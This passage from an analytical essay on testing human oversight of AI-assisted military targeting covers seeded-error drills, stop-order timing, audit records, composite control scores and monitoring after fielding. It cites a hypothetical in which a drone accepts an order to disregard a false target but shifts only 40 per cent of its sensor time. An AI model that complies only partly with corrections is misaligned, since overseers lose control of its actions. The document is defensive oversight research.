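The score separates discernment from a general reluctance to approve. A very cautious staff might also catch 54 of the 60 errors, but reject 60 per cent of sound nominations. Its d′ would be 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0, which is lower than the hurried staff's 1.4, because it catches most errors by rejecting most nominations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun applying this theory to human oversight of AI. The formula assumes that both curves have the same spread, which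 may not hold for target files, so assessors should publish the two percentages alongside the score.

To turn the results into a maximum tempo, the commander has to set a standard before the exercise. Suppose the staff must catch at least 75 per cent of errors and reject no more than 10 per cent of sound nominations. At 400 nominations an hour they clearly fail. At 200 they catch exactly 75 per cent of errors, but with only 60 errors in the test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 84 per cent. At 100 the range is about 80 to 95 per cent. A careful commander would therefore set the limit at 100 nominations an hour for this staff, and perhaps run another session at 150.

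If 5 per cent of real nominations are wrong, the earlier formula for errors that pass review implies that this staff would approve one mistaken target every two hours at the slowest tempo and 12 every hour at the fastest. A commander might still accept the fastest tempo in an emergency, but would know roughly how many mistaken approvals to expect.

Even if the staff catch all 60 errors, their true miss rate could still be nearly 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A staff that misses one error in 20 has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 60 in a row. To show that their miss rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence level, the staff would have to catch about 300 seeded errors without a miss. These calculations assume that the errors are independent, so 60 nearly identical errors involving potato stores would provide much less information than 60 different ones.

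The organisers also need to vary the order of the sessions. If the fastest session always comes last, they can't tell whether the staff missed errors because they were hurried or because they were tired. The three sessions last 21 hours in total and take up 420 hours of reviewers' time, not counting the time spent writing the files. That is a lot to spend on a training exercise, but most weapons tests cost far more.

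### Time, stopping and working without the system

The time available runs from when a reviewer can open a file to the last moment when a refusal would still make a difference. The time needed is how long similar reviewers take to reach their best accuracy without a deadline. The earlier calculation of staff capacity assumed a fixed time for each review, and an exercise can test whether that time is realistic.

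Computer logs record how long a file was open, but not whether anyone was reading it. The share of nominations for which reviewers have less time than they need is a more useful measure than the average time available. Suppose a review takes 12 minutes, and reviewers have 15 minutes for each of 80 nominations but only two minutes for each of another 20. The average is 12.4 minutes, yet the reviewers can't properly check a fifth of the nominations.

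To test whether people can stop a mistake, organisers can tell one analyst during an exercise that an approved target is wrong. They then record how long each step takes and whether the order to stop reaches the aircrew in time. The headquarters where an analyst recognised the farm cooperative's trucks would have failed this test. Assessors should publish the failures and the longest delays along with the median. If a headquarters succeeds in 17 of 20 drills with a median delay of four minutes, but all three failures happened at night, the night shift has a serious problem that the median doesn't show.

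A system may not have changed course even after an order is acknowledged. Richard and colleagues explain that a correction has to reach every later decision that relied on the mistake, and that harm can build up before it does. For example, an analyst may remove a warehouse from the target list while it remains in the weapons plan and the commander's summary. An assessment should therefore measure the time until the mistake has been removed from every place it was copied.

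Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes scoring a correction by dividing the change it produces by the change the operator intended. In his hypothetical example, a commander orders drones to disregard a false target. One drone accepts the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4. The ratio suits adjustments like this, but not an order to abort a strike, where anything less than complete obedience is a failure.

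The staff should also practise without the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves, but they give no data. To collect some, the headquarters could switch the system off for a day every six months and compare the staff's accuracy and output with earlier results, ideally including some from before the system arrived. Output will almost certainly fall, because the software is meant to save work. It would be more worrying if accuracy fell or if nobody knew how to build a target file.

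A planned outage is easier to handle than many real failures because everyone knows the system is off. Some exercises should leave the system running with a frozen data feed, so that the map looks normal but stops changing. Assessors should include in the results how long it takes someone to notice.

### Objections and records

Officers may recognize an error and have time to stop it, but stay silent because a senior colleague has already agreed with the software. An anonymous survey can ask juniors whether they feel free to object, though some may not know how they would behave until they are in that position. A better test is to give a junior officer accurate information that contradicts the software's recommendation, then observe whether the officer raises it and how others respond.

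Suppose organisers run this test 20 times. The juniors recognise the contradiction in 18 cases and mention it in 15, but the objection reaches someone with authority to halt the strike in only six. Since most of the juniors spoke up, the headquarters should look at what happened to the other nine objections. If only three had spoken up, it would need to ask why the others kept quiet. Senior officers who know the purpose of the test may be unusually receptive to objections, so organisers should mix these cases into ordinary training. They also need to count how often an objection receives a reasoned answer, because a commander can listen carefully to an objection and rightly reject it.

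Investigators should be able to work out afterwards how the headquarters reached its decision. The organisers can test this by giving an outside team the normal records from one nomination and asking what the software proposed, what data it used, how old the data were, which settings were in force and what the approving officer saw. They then compare the team's answers with a complete record they kept separately. For Minab, a good record would let investigators find out in an afternoon whether anyone saw a warning about old data.

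Richard and colleagues describe software that records everything an AI agent receives from its tools and databases, so that testers can later replay a run with the same inputs. The replay can include only what was recorded, and even a perfect recording of the software may omit a conversation between two officers that settled the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Investigators would then at least know whom to ask about conversations the software didn't record.

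### One score or several

Commanders and legislators will probably want a single number that summarizes all of this. Suppose a headquarters is scored from 0 to 1 on six measures, and gets 0.9 on five of them but 0.2 on its ability to stop a strike. The minimum, 0.2, is a much better warning than the respectable-looking average of 0.78, because understanding an error very well won't help if nobody can stop the attack.

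Two proposals from 2026 illustrate the choice, though neither is an established standard. Sahoo scores control over AI agents by the lowest of six measures. At the worst point in his drone scenario, the six range from 0.58 to 1.0, so the score is 0.58 and the drones may take only reversible actions. The average would have been 0.78, which on his scale would have triggered closer monitoring but left the drones' freedom of action unchanged.

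*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum instead. The weights, which the paper describes as illustrative, are 0.25 for being able to understand the system, 0.25 for predicting it, 0.30 for overriding it, 0.10 for having time to intervene and 0.10 for auditing it. In one of the paper's cases, the pass mark is 0.875. A system with full marks for everything except override, where it gets 0.60, scores 0.88 and passes. Nayak and colleagues point this out and conclude that assessors must also check each component separately. That check is essential because a system that leaves no time to intervene could still score 0.90.

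Taking the minimum has drawbacks of its own. It hides improvement outside the weakest area, and one faulty measurement can lower the whole score. It also treats a 0.2 for record-keeping as equivalent to a 0.2 for stopping a strike, although nobody has shown the two are equally serious. Sahoo accepts that his measures still need calibrating against evidence.

Setting a separate pass mark for each measure, in its own units, would be better. A headquarters might have to catch 75 per cent of seeded errors, stop at least 19 of 20 mistaken strikes in time, and enable investigators to reconstruct nine decisions out of ten. It would pass only if it met every mark. This keeps the main advantage of using the minimum score without converting minutes and percentages to a common scale. A legislator would have to read a short table instead of one number, which seems reasonable.

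### Can an exercise show what would happen in a war?

No exercise reproduces the fear and responsibility of combat. Organisers can run sessions at night, add interruptions and continue for several days, as in the two-week exercise with the division and brigades, but everyone knows that the targets aren't real. If people generally do worse under severe stress, a staff that catches only 40 per cent of errors in an exercise should not work at that tempo in a war, and one that catches 90 per cent might not do as well in a war. But some people might do worse in an exercise because they take it less seriously than a war. The results are therefore better for comparing tempos or procedures than for predicting the error rate in a campaign.

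Staff who know that some files contain planted errors may check more carefully than usual. In the worked exercise, one file in 20 was wrong on purpose, so reviewers would soon realise that errors were being planted. Organisers can instead spread fewer errors over months of routine training and compare the results with those from an announced test. If reviewers catch 85 per cent of the errors in the announced test and 55 per cent in routine training, the lower figure is the better guide to how they perform on an ordinary shift.

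Expecting planted errors might also help keep staff alert, since people seem to pay closer attention when they keep seeing a system fail. The benefit would probably last only as long as the headquarters kept planting errors in its training files.

Once a score affects careers or budgets, commands will look for easy ways to raise it. They might send their best shift to the test, pass old questions to colleagues or tell reviewers to reject anything unusual. To counter the first two, people from outside the command should pick the shift at random and write the test files. Counting the sound nominations that reviewers reject deals with the third. Sahoo notes that adversaries might also degrade the readings so that the rules force a system into a more restricted mode, and suggests varying the thresholds within approved limits and keeping them secret.

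Militaries have good reason to keep some results secret too. If an enemy knew that a headquarters missed most errors above 200 nominations an hour, it might send out enough decoys to push the staff past that rate. But complete secrecy would leave the public dependent on the military's assurances. Sahoo proposes classifying technical details, publishing combined scores, and reporting to civilian overseers that an incident happened, who was accountable and what changed. A legislature's defence committee could see the full results in private if the military gave it access.

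### Monitoring after fielding

Once the system is in use, the headquarters can't safely plant false targets in a live list, but it can plant them in short monthly sessions on a separate training copy. For real operations, an independent team could review a random sample of approved nominations again, with as much time as it needs. The team should start from the original images and reports, not the software's summary. It may find errors that the normal process missed, perhaps before anyone acts on them.

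After each strike, the headquarters should also check what had been at the site, wherever it can. Routine logs can supply the time spent on each review, the reasons for rejections, failed attempts to stop an action, and changes to thresholds or data feeds. The headquarters should break these down by hour, season and type of target.

AI agents need further checks. Richard and colleagues describe running an agent repeatedly on the same task to learn how much its behaviour normally varies, then watching for larger changes once it is in use. Someone then has to investigate whether the change was justified. They also discuss renewing approval when behaviour changes beyond a set point, and giving test evidence an expiry date. The same idea could apply to the staff, because a result from March is weak evidence about a headquarters where most of the reviewers arrived in August.

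Any officer on watch should have the authority to pause a feed or function immediately if it seems to be producing dangerous errors. An officer who notices a bad batch of nominations at night can't wait for a committee to meet. The commander can review a brief pause the same day. Some pauses will be mistaken, but the commander should not punish an officer who had reasonable grounds, because others would then hesitate to pause a system when they should.

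The commander can sometimes limit how the system is used instead of switching it off. If the staff fail to catch enough errors at 200 nominations an hour, the commander could return to 100. If the rankings are unreliable, analysts could work through the list in a different order and keep using the map. Sahoo's framework has a similar series of steps, ranging from extra checks to stopping all autonomous action, though the cut-off points are his own and untested.

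It should be harder to restart a system after a failed test than to pause it. A commander who is short of targets has a reason to restart too early, so an independent test office should confirm that the problem is fixed before a restart. The Pentagon's test office would need more staff to do this. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Feinberg's memo put in charge of overseeing Maven, would be an awkward choice because it also ranks AI projects by speed under the January strategy. In an emergency, the commander might need to restart the system without the test office's agreement. The commander should then authorize the restart in their own name, for a limited period, and tell the next higher headquarters.
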